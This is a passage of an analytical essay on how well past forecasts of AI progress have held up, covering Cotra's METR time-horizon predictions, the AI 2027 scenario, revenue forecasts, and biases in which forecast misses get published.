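An outcome of 48 hours would be 1.68 doublings above Cotra's 20th percentile, 1 above her median and 0.26 above her 80th percentile. Multiplying these distances by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0.34, 0.50 and 0.21, which add up to a score of 1.05. Her forecast scores better than the four-month trend if the outcome is below 34 hours and worse if it is above that.

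#### Allowing for error in the outcome

The table does not account for uncertainty in the measured outcome. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.93 doublings.

Suppose METR reports 48 hours at the end of the year with the same relative error. The true horizon could then be well below or above 48. One solution is to calculate each forecast's score for every plausible true value and average the results, weighting each value by its probability. If the error follows a normal curve in doublings, centred on the estimate, the scores are:

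| Forecast median | Outcome exactly 48 hours | Averaged over the error |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, 18 hours | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| Cotra, 24 hours | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| Four-month trend, 48 hours | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Every score gets worse, because no forecast can match a value that nobody knows exactly. The gap between forecasts is what matters, and Cotra's gap to the four-month trend shrinks from 0.76 to 0.49. There would be a 30% chance that the true horizon was below 34 hours, in which case her forecast would have been the better one.

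This correction is only right for a forecast of the true horizon. A forecast of what METR will report should be scored against the reported number, and its interval should already include METR's error. Cotra's forecast mixes the two. Her median was for the longest *reported* horizon, but for the 80th percentile she expected a horizon too long for METR to measure, and gave 40 hours as her guess at the true one.

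#### The March revision

By March 2026, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She did not take this number literally, but the results on individual tasks also impressed her. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

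Most of the change comes from the new starting point. Starting from 12 hours in early February, a seven-month doubling time gives 35 hours by the end of December, a four-month doubling time gives 78, and METR's most recent doubling time of 89 days gives 156. But starting from the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives only 15 hours, which was her 20th percentile in January.

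The revision should get its own score rather than replace her January forecast. It has no interval, but if we give it a median of 100 hours and the same spread as the January forecast, it scores better than that forecast for outcomes above 49 hours.

The evidence since then is inconclusive. METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is just above Cotra's 20th percentile. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces Benjamin Todd's indirect estimate, based on Anthropic's capability index, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon and it still holds at the end of the year, Cotra's original forecast and the four-month trend will score nearly the same.

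The November update by Kinniment and colleagues changed the tasks again, so a year-end horizon may not be on the same scale as Cotra's forecast. She had expected METR to need new tasks and chose not to adjust for them.

She also doubts that the scale will mean the same thing for longer tasks. People can often divide a month of programming into smaller jobs, which is much harder to do with an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably manage 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any size, and the horizon could grow very fast without an equally large gain in ability. METR tries to exclude such cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but it is much less clear whether the pieces of a large software project are separate.

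Cotra also forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of 2026. The record was then 154, held by Gemini 3 Pro, and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. That trend gives about 166 for early September. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166. Cotra's forecast was on course by this measure, although the index and the horizon both try to track the same progress.

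### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Readers can check whether events happen as quickly as the scenario describes, but they can't apply a proper scoring rule to it because it is a single detailed story without a forecast interval.

Early results fell short of the scenario's forecasts. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario required 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The actual score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. Scores had risen by 11 points instead of 21, about half the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project later graded all the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 and put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that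 the scenario places two years after publication would take just over three years.

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He added that 2027 had only ever been a central estimate. His revised forecast put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence at around 2034.

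The next year of results made the scenario look better. Another commenter in the 2025 thread had pointed out that its fast curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes that August. He couldn't see how any model would close an eightfold gap by December. None did, but METR's chart gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. On that measure, the scenario was wrong by only a few months. (METR had enlarged its suite in between, which lengthened some recent horizons.)

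In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, Kokotajlo told readers that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", as Mother Jones reports. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up that METR found several months *ahead* of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their own successors.)

Compared with work inside AI companies, the scenario still looks far too fast. It has models completing months-long software tasks by late 2026, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that it overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. Part of that gap existed from the start, because the scenario used METR's task lengths and its authors had warned that real work could be quite different. A grade for AI 2027 therefore needs to specify a date and a measure,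 since the grade would have been "too fast" on almost any measure in mid-2025 but depended on the measure chosen by late 2026.

### Which way the errors lean

People often say that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's wider effects. The crowd forecasts of 2021 and 2022 fit the first half of that claim, as do the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures the length of task a model can do without writing out any reasoning. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, released in September 2026, is between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly the whole test, but even its low end exceeds the 2028 forecast.

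The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) recalls three predictions for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of all software code by the end of the year. According to the centre, none of this had happened by mid-January 2026. Nobody can score these predictions properly because they came without probabilities, and some may have been wrong only about the timing.

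Good benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. Someone could have forecast the index perfectly and still been badly wrong about how well the models would do these tasks.

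But there are clear exceptions on both sides. AI 2027's figure for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and so was the 87% for the best scaffolds. Among the wider effects, thezvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic was higher, at 1.9, or about 1.7 counting only the 80% of the extra speed that METR attributes to AI. At the bottom of METR's interval, this adjusted figure would still be 1.4.

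Revenue has also grown faster than forecast. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would be about $17 billion a year later, but it was $30.5 billion. Part of the error may come from the starting figure of $4.5 billion, which the survey's organisers supplied. One of her friends estimated the starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to that estimate gives $24 billion, which removes about 60% of the error, measured as a ratio.

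Forecast errors on benchmarks may depend on how much room is left above the current score. The 2021 forecasters started from about 7% on MATH, so the score could rise far above their forecast but had little room to fall below it. A forecast of 87% can be at most 13 points too low, and flawed questions may make some of those points unreachable. Overestimates should therefore become more common as scores approach 100%, even if forecasters become no more optimistic.

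### Which misses get written up

Published cases can also show a pattern that is absent from the full set of forecasts. Suppose that ten of 100 benchmark forecasts are far too low and ten are far too high. A model that beats expectations by 40 points makes news, but a score that fails to rise usually doesn't. If people write about eight of the low forecasts and two of the high ones, 80% of the published misses will be forecasts that were too low, even though low and high misses were equally common.

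Selection may work the other way for predictions about AI's wider effects, because executives' bold claims are easy to remember and check. A cautious prediction that AI will have little effect on an industry attracts less attention, even when it proves wrong. Reviews of old predictions can be selective in either direction. The Argument, an online magazine, looked back at predictions for 2025 and criticised people whose dislike of AI had led them to conclude that it would have little economic impact.

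Successful forecasts are also more likely to be chosen for review. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* looks back at an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo and discusses what came true and what did not. The exercise is useful, but few magazines would interview someone whose forecast from the same year was forgettable. The forecast of Astra's horizon without written reasoning is another selected case, since the researchers returned to it after a new model had far exceeded it.

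A fairer test uses sets of forecasts that were registered together and all scored, however they turned out. Three such sets include forecasts about AI benchmarks and have results.

| Set of forecasts | Benchmarks | Wider effects |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, for 2022 | Far too low on MATH, too low on MMLU, too high on image models' resistance to attack | Not included |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for 2025 | Too low on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | No comparable short-term question on AI |
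| Cotra's survey answers, for 2025 | Too high on nearly every benchmark | Revenue too low, public concern about AI too high |

Cotra greatly underestimated progress on only one benchmark, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score jumped from about 2% to about 24% when OpenAI announced o3, a week after she registered her forecast. Her other benchmark forecasts for that year were too high, so judging her by FrontierMath alone would wrongly suggest that she underestimates AI.

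The complete sets of forecasts therefore support the claim that forecasters used to underestimate progress on benchmarks. They give no good reason to raise every benchmark forecast today, and they contain almost nothing on wider effects. Only three sets cover benchmarks, and the most recent, by a single forecaster, tends to overestimate progress. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least six independent sets would be needed before the chance of them all erring in the same direction fell below 5%.
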